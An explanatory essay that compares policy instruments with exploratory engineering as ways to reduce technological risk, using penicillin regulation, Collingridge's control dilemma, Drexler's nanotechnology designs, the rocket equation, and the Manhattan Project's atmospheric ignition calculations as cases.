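# Policy and exploratory engineering as ways to make technological progress safer

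## Two ways to make a dangerous technology safer

New technologies often create new dangers, and there are two broad ways to reduce them. A policy-level approach changes what people are allowed, required and given incentives to do, through instruments such as bans, licences, inspection and treaties. Exploratory engineering uses known science to work out what a technology could do before anyone can build it, how it could cause harm, and which designs would prevent that harm. In the early history of penicillin, a scientist saw a danger early and a government acted on what he told it, but the danger still came about.

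### Fleming's warning

Near the end of his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Alexander Fleming (1945) warned about the danger of taking too little of the drug. Overdoses were of little concern because penicillin was practically non-poisonous. But bacteriologists could already make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to concentrations too weak to kill them, and the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. Fleming imagined a man who buys penicillin in a shop for a sore throat, takes too small a dose and passes the surviving bacteria to his wife. She gets pneumonia, and dies because penicillin no longer works against it.

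Fleming was right about the mechanism. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) traces the spread of resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of hospital infections. By the late 1960s, more than 80% of *S. aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin, both in and outside hospitals. Resistant bacteria of all kinds now contribute to more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States.

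Fleming's warnings were partly heeded. In 1947 the British government asked him and three other specialists whether the public could safely have unrestricted access to penicillin. All four said no. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Earl of Listowel told the House of Lords when presenting the resulting Bill that the public would get the drug only from a doctor, a dentist or a vet, or from a chemist on a prescription from one of them. A later debate in Hansard (1950) shows the Penicillin Act in operation. Stewart found that the Food and Drug Administration in the United States had made antibiotics prescription-only by 1953, and that an official there gave resistant strains as one of the reasons.

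The law closed the route to resistance that Fleming had described, but resistance came by other routes, one of which had already come up in the Lords. Lord Strabolgi read out letters from a colleague of Fleming's, Dr E. W. Fish, who worried that practitioners would prescribe penicillin lozenges in large numbers. Patients would then suck them now and then for some chronic complaint, making their mouths an ideal breeding ground for resistant bacteria. Fish suggested a limit of two dozen lozenges at a time. He also said that Fleming felt more strongly than he did that the law should go no further than the Bill. Listowel answered that quantities were a matter for the medical profession.

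Doctors did not keep antibiotic use down. According to Time, Maxwell Finland of Harvard Medical School blamed overuse for the penicillin resistance found in three in four of a series of staphylococcus infections at Boston City Hospital. Many of the patients had never taken the drug and must have caught strains that were already resistant. As late as 2014, according to Science News, American doctors prescribed close to 266 million outpatient courses of antibiotics, at least 30% of which were probably unnecessary.

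Farming was another route to resistance, one Fleming could hardly have foreseen. In 1949 researchers found by accident that antibiotics make livestock grow faster. The United States licensed antibiotic feed in 1951, and the British Parliament changed the law to allow it in 1953, although members seem to have known about the risk. An official inquiry, the Swann report, did not argue for a partial ban until 1969.

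Nobody knows how much worse things would have been without the Act. Stewart thinks Fleming's public warnings probably reduced misuse somewhat. But I think foresight deserves limited credit, because a correct prediction protected people only as far as institutions acted on it, and they acted on the particular danger that the experts had spelled out.

### What counts as policy

A policy-level approach makes a technology safer through rules and institutions. The Penicillin Act is a typical example, since it changed how penicillin reached patients without changing the drug.

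A ban forbids an activity altogether. A moratorium forbids it for a time, usually until stated questions are answered. A licence reserves the activity for people who meet some condition, which under the Penicillin Act was a professional qualification. A standard specifies what a product must achieve or how its makers must build it. Inspectors check whether people follow the rules. In the Commons debate in Hansard (1947), Mr Linstead, the MP for Putney, complained that the Penicillin Bill contained no specific power of enforcement and suggested using the inspectors who already enforced the law on poisons.

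Other policy instruments work through money or agreement. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Insurance lets them pay a premium in advance to cover that possible bill, and insurers can charge careless customers more. States have no common government above them, but they can commit by treaty to restrain themselves and sometimes to let others check that they do. Governments can also steer research without forbidding anything, by refusing to fund risky experiments or by funding protective technologies so that they arrive earlier relative to dangerous ones, a strategy known as differential technological development.

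All of these can also cause harm. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats a regulation, like the technology it governs, as carrying both opportunities and risks, because a rule that reduces one harm can create another and people may evade it.

### What counts as exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering is a term associated above all with the engineer Eric Drexler. *Exploratory Engineering*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, explains that engineers normally design things to be manufactured, whereas an exploratory design shows what some future manufacturing process could produce. The entry concerns capabilities and does not mention risk. Here the term also covers using the same kind of analysis to work out what harm a system that nobody can yet build could do, and how its designers could prevent it.

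Ordinary safety engineering deals with systems that exist. Engineers crash a car or load a beam until it breaks, then correct the design based on what they measure. Exploratory engineers have no system to test, so they must rely on principles that will still hold when it is built, such as the conservation of energy or a mathematical theorem. This considerably narrows the questions they can answer. Often the analysis can give only a bound, such as the maximum energy that a certain kind of device could release.

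Forecasting is different again, because a forecaster tries to predict when a technology will arrive and what people will choose to do with it. Fleming's lecture included a claim about nature, that weak doses breed resistant bacteria. He could check this in a dish, so it was not exploratory engineering in the strict sense. His warning that the danger would come from people dosing themselves was a forecast about manufacturers, shops and patients. Even the near-term part of that forecast was easy to get wrong. Stewart quotes a physician who argued in 1944 that penicillin carried less danger of resistance than the older sulfonamide drugs because it was too awkward for patients to administer themselves, but an oral form went on sale in 1951.

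Much of today's safety is reactive. After an accident, investigators found the cause, and a rule or redesign followed. Proactive safety means looking for hazards before anyone gets hurt. Exploratory engineering is proactive by definition, while policy can be either. Reacting is often good enough when the first accident is small, but it becomes a poor plan as the worst possible first accident becomes more severe.

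### The control dilemma

Acting early is difficult for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and people can still control it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

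*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) uses Collingridge's example of the motor car to separate a "prediction horn" from a "control horn". In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. The harms are now easy to list, but change is hard because so many other things have come to depend on the car.

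Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better would fail. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep several options open, which in practice favours many small units over a few very large ones. He admitted that this flexibility is usually expensive. Croy objects that without some ability to predict, developers cannot tell how much flexibility to pay for in a particular case. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. Croy argues that the ability to predict is a matter of degree, since people could foresee the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908.

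I think Croy has the better of this exchange, and exploratory engineering depends on his being right.

The dilemma puts the two approaches in conflict over timing. Policy has the most power before the facts about a technology are known, so its advocates want to act early and accept some ignorance. Exploratory engineers try to learn those facts sooner, while people can still influence how the technology develops.

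In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article from about 2016, Edward Parson restated Collingridge's dilemma as a tension between knowledge conditions and control conditions. Knowledge conditions concern what the risks are, which activities drive them and by what mechanism. Control conditions concern the technical, legal, administrative and political means to intervene. Collingridge tied both to the age of the technology. Parson argued that they also vary with the kind of risk, and he sorted past and present cases accordingly.

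| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Workable, though often late | Combustion pollutants, industrial waste |
| Complex system with rare, severe failures | Limited | Strong: few or standardised facilities, redundant safeguards | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
| Extreme risk from research itself | Very weak | Strong: public funding, small research communities | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders |
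| Newly discovered mechanism of harm | Disputed at first | Weak: the product is already in wide use | Smog, damage to the ozone layer |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak | Weak: users are dispersed | Smartphones, genetic enhancement |
| Loosely defined technology | Weak: mechanisms differ | Weak: rules miss their target | Synthetic biology, artificial intelligence |

Exploratory engineering is most promising for the first row. A technology can be new while the physics and chemistry of its harms are already known; as Parson puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." An engineer in 1908, for example, could have calculated the energy of a car collision or analysed a car's exhaust. But scientists identified how exhaust turns into smog only in the 1950s, and the engineer could not have used the laws of nature to predict how many cars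 people would buy. Similarly, penicillin had a well-understood mechanism, but its harm depended on the habits of doctors, patients and farmers.

In the second and third rows, strong control made up for poor knowledge. Parson is careful about calling these cases successes, because a few decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of a very rare one. He also allows that people in the research cases may have gambled and been lucky.

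For the harder kinds of risk, he recommends something from each approach. Risk assessors should explore possible pathways to harm and put bounds on them, even where they cannot establish facts to the usual scientific standard. Regulators should be more willing to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they want, as long as they can tighten or loosen them later. He concedes that this would shift some power from elected bodies to technical ones. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* also recommends rules with periodic review as the default for emerging technologies.

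Members of Parliament argued about much the same thing in 1947. Sir John Mellor accepted that penicillin needed some control, but he called it "a novel step" to restrict a substance that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug. He told the Commons that knowledge of its effects was at an early stage, and he wanted the Act to lapse after five years so that Parliament could reconsider it. The government had considered naming streptomycin, a newer antibiotic, in the Bill but decided that it knew too little, so it took a power to add similar substances by regulation instead. In a further debate in Hansard (1947), one MP protested that this would let a minister control substances that nobody had yet discovered.

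### Four questions for every case

The two approaches differ in emphasis, and most real cases mix them. A regulator needs some understanding of the hazard before writing a rule, and an engineer's safe design protects nobody until somebody adopts it, pays for it or requires it. The paired labels used here are not standard in the literature, and both kinds of work usually go by other names.

Cases as different as a steam boiler and an encryption scheme can be compared by what people must know, who must act and what the work produces. Exploratory engineering requires knowledge of the laws that govern the system, while a policymaker also needs to know how people will respond to a rule. A handful of specialists can carry out an analysis, but a treaty requires governments to act, and a prescription rule requires action from every pharmacist in the country. Exploratory engineering may produce a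 bound, a design or a warning, while policy may produce an enforceable duty or a change in incentives.

Exploratory engineering and policy fail in different ways. An exploratory engineering analysis fails if it leaves out a mechanism that nobody has discovered, or if it is sound but nobody with power acts on it. A policy rule fails if people evade it or nobody checks whether they comply. Sometimes it fails because the legislature that made it later relaxes it, as happened with penicillin in animal feed.

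## How engineers reason about machines that cannot yet be built

Exploratory engineers have nothing to test, so Eric Drexler picked designs he could analyse reliably, even if that made them slow, heavy or hard to manufacture.

Drexler worked this way before he had a name for it. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (McCray, 2015) describes his 1979 master's thesis at MIT, a design for a sail of thin metal film a few kilometres across that sunlight would push through space. Nobody could make such a sail, so Drexler also designed a machine, small enough to fit in the space shuttle, that would produce the film in orbit. He made some small pieces of film in a laboratory to support the idea. By 1990 he had taught a course at Stanford called "Nanotechnology and Exploratory Engineering". He wrote about the approach in a 1991 essay, *Exploring Future Technologies*, and then in an appendix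 to *Nanosystems* (1992), his book on machines that would build products out of molecules.

### Drexler's method

Exploratory engineering begins with a function, such as putting a payload into orbit. A conventional engineer would look for the design that does this best for the money. Drexler explains in his later book *Radical Abundance* (quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*) that exploratory engineers want confident knowledge rather than a competitive product.

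Next, the designer rejects every idea that depends on uncertain science. Phoenix's *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* quotes two of the rules from *Nanosystems*, which exclude any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or that needs a material stronger than those accepted physics describes. Szabo's *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994) also places wormholes, for example, outside the method because they depend on physics that is too new, and a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting because it would first need a scientific discovery.

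The designer then accepts a worse machine if its behavior is easier to predict. For his molecular machines, Drexler chose stiff, diamond-like parts over the flexible proteins that living cells use. A protein's shape depends on a delicate balance of energies, so a small error in a simulation can give the wrong answer. A stiff part behaves much the same even if the simulated forces are slightly off. Drexler (2013) acknowledges in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that stiff parts will be among the hardest to make. He could accept this difficulty because he was not trying to make them yet. In his view, researchers currently have to choose between devices that suit the laboratory and devices they can model with confidence.

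Generous design margins protect the result against errors in the estimates. For example, heat makes every molecule jiggle, and a strong enough jolt could knock a part into the wrong position. Drexler typically wants an energy barrier of more than 50 *k*T between the right position and a wrong one, where *k*T is the typical energy of thermal motion. The chance that a random jolt clears the barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height, so at 50 *k*T it is about e⁻⁵⁰, or 1 in 5 × 10²¹. If the barrier were a fifth lower than estimated, the chance would still be only about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷.

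The conclusion is a lower bound. If a deliberately clumsy design could do the job, the best possible design could do it at least as well.

A designer can conclude that a machine would work if somebody built it, even when the tools to make it do not exist yet. Today's tools limit what people can make, but they do not affect how a machine would behave once it existed.

### The rocket equation

Drexler uses spaceflight as an example. In a 2009 post, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, he points out that nobody in the early twentieth century had the expertise or metalworking techniques to build a large rocket. But engineers understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure reasonably well. Those who studied the question were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

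The central calculation is short. A rocket accelerates by throwing exhaust backwards, and it gets lighter as it burns its propellant. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of spaceflight, published the resulting equation in 1903:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the total change in speed that the rocket can achieve, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty tanks. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s. Roughly 7.8 km/s of this is the speed of the orbit itself, and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance on the way. An exhaust speed of 3.0 km/s is a cautious assumption, since the energy from burning hydrogen in oxygen would allow a little over 5 km/s at most. Rearranging the equation gives:

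m₀ / m₁ = e^(9.4 / 3.0) ≈ 23

The fuelled rocket must therefore weigh about 23 times as much as the empty one. This leaves only 4.4% of the launch weight for the tanks, engines and payload together, which is very hard to achieve.

A second stage makes the problem much easier. If the rocket drops its first set of tanks and engines halfway, each stage has to supply only 4.7 km/s, and e^(4.7 / 3.0) is about 4.8. About 21% of each stage's starting weight can then be its structure and whatever it carries.

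The engineer still has to guess how light the tanks and engines can be. The table gives the payload that a 100-tonne rocket could put into orbit if they made up 10%, 15% or 20% of each stage's own fuelled weight.

| Number of stages | Structure 10% | Structure 15% | Structure 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Cannot reach orbit | Cannot reach orbit | Cannot reach orbit |
| Two | 1.5 tonnes | 0.5 tonnes | 0.01 tonnes |
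| Three | 2.2 tonnes | 1.3 tonnes | 0.7 tonnes |

An engineer who expected 10% could assume 15% to be safe, and the two-stage rocket would still carry half a tonne. At 20% it barely works, but adding a third stage solves the problem. More stages mean more engines and more possible failures, so a company selling launches might hate the idea. But for someone who only wants to know whether orbital flight is possible, adding a stage is an easy way to become more confident that it is. The calculations leave out steering and engine reliability, which need separate arguments. Still, anyone with Tsiolkovsky's equation could have done these calculations decades before Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957.

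### What the calculation leaves open

The rocket equation doesn't predict when a rocket will be built. One of the best-known pieces of exploratory engineering shows how much such dates can vary. In a talk in 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the known laws of physics would allow people to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. According to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, he admitted that he had no clear idea of how anyone would make or use machines that small. He offered $1,000 for a working electric motor no more than 1/64 of an inch on any side, and another $1,000 for a page of text shrunk to 1/25,000 of its size. Physics allowed both, but he paid for the motor in 1960 and for the page in 1985.

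People's decisions greatly affect when a technology is developed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book on machines that could copy themselves, argues against the idea that technologies arrive on a fixed schedule. It disputes the claim that nobody could have landed on the Moon before 1969, citing Robert Goddard's 1919 paper on sending a small payload there and designs for crewed moon rockets from the 1930s and 1940s.

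Solar sails developed more slowly because money was short. McCray recounts that the physicist Richard Garwin published equations for them in 1958, and that the head of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed sending one to meet Halley's Comet. Inflation and budget deficits ended the mission. When the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, planned a test flight for 2015, it chose small spacecraft instead of an enormous sail like Drexler's. His thesis had shown that a sail could work, but other people decided when to fly one and what it would look like.

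Szabo, an enthusiast for the method, recognised that it leaves out costs. He wanted people to accompany their designs with "exploratory business plans" that included cost projections and cash flows. He drew up several himself, including one for mining gold on Mars.

Drexler defends using analyses without dates or costs to guide policy. In an abstract for *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, he argues that big decisions about health care or the climate already depend on some picture of future technology, which often comes from extending a trend or from an unspoken assumption that nothing much will change. He claims only that his alternative can answer a "limited yet illuminating range of questions", according to the summary of his Oxford lecture, Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013).

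### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

The same reasoning applies to harmful functions. In an extract from *Radical Abundance* in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, Drexler observes that one successful design can validate an engineering concept, however many earlier versions failed. One workable design for a dangerous machine therefore proves that the danger exists, even if a hundred other designs fail.

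Proving that a technology is safe is much harder, because the claim has to cover every design that anyone might build. A safe design proves that a careful builder could avoid the harm, and it gives regulators something to require, but it does not stop a careless or hostile builder from choosing a different one. For example, a rocket designed to carry weather instruments is no evidence that rockets cannot carry bombs.

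Cautious assumptions about performance are also misleading when the aim is to reassure, because they understate what a machine could do. The two-stage rocket in the table lifts only 1.5 tonnes because the engineer chose to assume a poor engine. With good hydrogen engines and an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, the same 100 tonnes would lift about 7.3 tonnes. A general who took the first figure as the most an enemy's rocket could carry would be wrong by a factor of about five. An analyst who wants to rule out a harm has to show that it could not happen even with the best engine and the lightest tanks that physics permits.

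Engineers can sometimes show that no design for a machine will work, because a law or theorem covers every design at once. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, rules out whole classes of machine. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) includes Alan Turing among its examples of exploratory engineers, since he described both the capabilities and the limitations of mechanical computers in the 1930s, several years before anyone worked out how to build them. (The paper also extends the method to AI agents, which it acknowledges stretches Drexler's definition.) But few hazards are subject to such a law or theorem, and a determined opponent can keep looking for a design that the analyst missed. Exploratory engineering is therefore usually better at showing that a danger is possible than at ruling it out.

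An alarm of this kind is also limited, because it shows that somebody could build the dangerous machine but not whether anyone would want to or could afford to.

### Objections to the method

Chemists were among the first to attack Drexler's designs, and some of their objections were specific enough to check. Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, asked several MIT chemists for their views. Robert Silby complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid mechanical parts, when they vibrate and bend. Rick Danheiser said that some of the structures in Drexler's design for a tiny mechanical computer could not exist.

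In principle, calculation can answer Silby's objection. Two years later, Drexler's *Nanosystems* devoted one chapter to how far heat would move parts out of position and another to errors and damage. Danheiser's objection raises a more general problem. The natural reply to a flawed design is that some other design would work, and Garfinkel found that a student group at MIT took this for granted.

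That reply depends on the assumption that the designs fail for separate reasons. Suppose ten designs each have a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 1,000. But if the designers tested all ten with the same simulation, and there is a 10% chance that it leaves out something fatal to all of them, the chance that all ten fail is at least 1 in 10. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is a serious worry here because the field, as Mody (2004) observes in *Small, but Determined*, depends heavily on computer simulations of things that nobody has made.

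Drexler's main reply is his method of picking stiff parts and well-understood reactions, so that even a moderately wrong model would lead to the right answer about them. He also told Garfinkel's readers that he urged his audiences to be "harshly critical" of anything labelled nanotechnology, including his own ideas.

A margin is a good defence against a wrong number but a weaker one against a process the engineer left out. It can cover rocket tanks that turn out 50% heavier than expected, but not fuel that eats through them. Szabo therefore goes too far when he says that no new discovery would invalidate designs based on thoroughly tested theories. Even if the theories are correct, the model that applies them to a particular machine can leave something out.

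Phoenix, who was research director of a group that studied the consequences of nanotechnology, tries to shift the burden of proof onto critics. He argues that scientists should look for specific errors and, if they find none, say "I don't know" and leave engineers to try the ideas. That is a fair demand of anyone who declares a machine impossible, but the absence of known errors is weak evidence that a design would work unless many competent people have looked for them. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) concluded that the mathematics in Drexler's book "seems to work enough to be interesting", even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler suggested. It also found very little recent technical writing on whether the machines are feasible, and only a handful of relevant experiments.

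Other critics accept that a design may be consistent but ask how anyone would get to the point of building it. James Nowick, then finishing a doctorate in chemistry at MIT, told Garfinkel that Drexler was acting as a visionary "without actually doing anything". Nowick said that nobody in his own field could publish a prediction without results. The rocket engineers could answer such critics more easily than Drexler can, because they needed better versions of existing tools, while he needs a long series of tools that do not exist, each of which would help to make the next.

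In a chapter of *Nanosystems*, Drexler works backwards from the finished factory. He looks for simpler systems that could build it, then for still simpler systems that could build those, until he reaches things that chemists might make by known methods. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares one such intermediate stage to a final base camp, which is easier to reach than the summit but close enough for the last climb. It also warns that glimpsing the summit does not mean it is near.

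A planned route to building a machine makes its design more credible, but every stage is another prediction about what people will manage to make. Rintamaki found that researchers had reached what he regards as the first of five milestones, picking up and putting down single atoms with the tip of a microscope, but that nobody had yet reached the third, building a motor in this way. So the objection still has some force more than thirty years after the book came out. It weakens the case for an expensive policy against the machines, though it does not show that they are impossible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* defends such work on the grounds that the alternative is to give up studying anything that people cannot build today. That is a good reason to pay for more analysis, which is cheap, but hardly a reason to ban anything.

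In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson calls Drexler one of his heroes and accepts nearly all of the physics in *Nanosystems*, saying that little in the book is likely to be very wrong. But Drexler also expects advanced nanotechnology to transform the world at "Internet speeds", and worries that whichever country is ahead could quickly gain a huge military advantage. Hanson finds no argument for this suddenness except that the finished technology could make things quickly. Jet planes can fly around the world quickly, he points out, but that hardly meant that the first country with any industry could conquer the world.

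Hanson argues that Drexler's technical conclusions are just as consistent with steady progress over a few more centuries, or with much slower progress over millennia. He guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, which left one to three centuries to go. One reader objected that this estimate assumed human minds would do all the work, and that intelligent machines could speed up progress.

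Drexler's own description of the method largely supports Hanson's point about timing. In a passage Hanson quotes, Drexler says exploratory engineering concerns the "timeless implications of known physical law" and not the "time-bound consequences of human actions". A sudden military imbalance would be a time-bound consequence. Drexler may be right to fear one, but he needs evidence about research budgets, rival governments and the pace of invention to show that it is likely.

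## Calculating whether a catastrophe is possible

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to try to rule out the possibility that a bomb would start runaway fusion in the air. They could not safely test this by detonating one, because runaway fusion would kill everyone.

### What the physicists knew before the first test

In July 1942 a small group met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among its members. Teller was already interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse and release more energy. He asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion heated the air enough to cause more fusions, the reaction could spread through the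 whole atmosphere.

In a 1991 interview that John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he worked out how readily two nitrogen nuclei would fuse and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Meanwhile J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, had gone to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled that Oppenheimer was also worried about the hydrogen in the oceans, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports Compton's recollection that the two men thought more experiments were needed to confirm that the air was safe.

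Nobody had done those experiments by July 1945, when the project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Wiescher and Langanke point out that without measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, the physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible. They did have calculations. Bethe said that Konopinski had improved on his own estimate at Los Alamos, and there are references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller.

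Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote LA-602, the detailed report that people now cite, in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, and it may not follow the earlier reasoning exactly. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger.

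Bethe told Horgan that on the day of the test he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and worried only that a part he had helped design would fail. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, was less sure. The flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### The 1946 calculation

LA-602 compares two rates. Fusion releases energy into the hot air, and radiation carries energy away. The authors called the ratio between them the safety factor:

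safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

A reaction can spread only if this number falls below 1.

The energy gain depends on how many nitrogen nuclei there are, how often they fuse and how much energy each fusion releases. Calculating the loss means following the energy from the nuclei to the electrons around them. Fast electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby. The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei.

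Since nobody had measured the fusion rate, the authors deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, an article on LessWrong, goes through their assumptions. The authors assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei would fuse if they collided with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion. This gave a cross-section (the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another) of about 2 barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. They also assumed that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although some possible reactions release less.

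Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. In relatively cool air, losses were thousands of times larger. But the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, and at about 10 MeV it was only 1.6. At that temperature, a fusion rate 60% higher than the authors assumed would have made gains equal to losses.

No bomb could have heated the air that much. A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air or water around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees. The hot region would also have to be large, because the fast particles that fusion produces travel about 57 metres through air and would escape from a smaller region before heating it.

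Such a ball contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, which have an average energy of 15 MeV each at a temperature of 10 MeV. Heating it would therefore take the energy of roughly 20,000 megatons of TNT, not counting what the electrons would absorb. Trinity released about 0.02 megatons, or about a millionth as much. The LessWrong article also accounts for the 99% of a fission bomb's energy that would not heat the air in the required way, and concludes that Trinity fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

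This second argument makes the low safety factor much less alarming. Even if the fusion rate were much higher than calculated, a bomb would still have been far too small to heat the air. The figure of 1.6 also leaves out one kind of energy loss. In a large enough ball of hot air, electrons would pass energy to the escaping light through collisions, which is called inverse Compton scattering. The report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, says this loss would make a chain reaction impossible even with much larger bombs, although Wiescher and Langanke read the preceding sentence as leaving that danger open.

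The report ends more cautiously. It allows for a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. It also warns that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

That work began in the early 1950s. According to Y-12, the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds used a purpose-built accelerator there to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei react. They found the rate too low for ignition to be a credible threat. The LessWrong article says the true cross-section is probably no more than 1 barn, half the value used in the 1946 paper. That would at least halve the gain and so at least double the lowest safety factor, to 3.2 or more.

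Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported a much harsher test. Physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Batzel directed, simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air and assumed reaction rates far above the measured ones. Fusion stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the original energy. They also simulated an explosion in a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and fusion added 0.006%. These results are more reassuring than the factor of 1.6 because they show how wrong the inputs could be without changing the answer.

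### Compton's three in a million

Popular accounts often say that the Manhattan Project went ahead after scientists calculated the odds of destroying the world at just under three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to her article, as quoted by Inside Science, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the odds had been worse than about three in a million, and calculation then put them "slightly less".

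No known calculation produced a probability like three in a million. The 1946 report gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, not a probability. Bethe said in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The figure has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is a ninth as large. Three in a million is probably best treated as Buck's report of a limit that Compton remembered setting, not as an estimate that anyone made.

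A three-in-a-million limit on the chance of killing everyone is less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance would mean about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

Bethe objected to talking about odds. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He was right that the air either can sustain the reaction or cannot, but people who rely on a calculation also need to know the probability that it is wrong.

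### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, weapons designers made a serious mistake in a related calculation. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused deaths, though the number of deaths is disputed.

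Nielsen gives the usual explanation. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected only lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion. But fast neutrons can also turn lithium-7 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. On this account, the designers left out a reaction, so adding a safety margin to the reactions they did include would not have helped.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. They work at Los Alamos, which took part in the original predictions. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time, since the estimated rate of the tritium reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when they simulated Bravo with modern software, lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's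 own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers may have misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they doubt anyone will ever know for certain.

Their evidence is stronger than that for the familiar story, which relies on recollection and the timing of the new measurements. It is still limited, because the paper gives only the conclusion and the calculations are in a separate Los Alamos report.

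Experts at a leading laboratory got Bravo's yield wrong by a factor of two or more. An error that size in the unsafe direction would have exceeded LA-602's safety factor of 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair to LA-602, which deliberately assumed the worst, while the Bravo team was trying to predict the most likely yield. Bravo is a good reason to distrust a best estimate as a safety limit, but it is weaker evidence against a calculation that uses a pessimistic value for every uncertain number, though even that kind of calculation can miss a process nobody thought of.

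### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why very small risk estimates need special care. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the answer holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could make an arithmetical mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

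P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The total risk is the chance that the argument is sound times the risk if it is sound, plus the chance that it is flawed times the risk if it is flawed.

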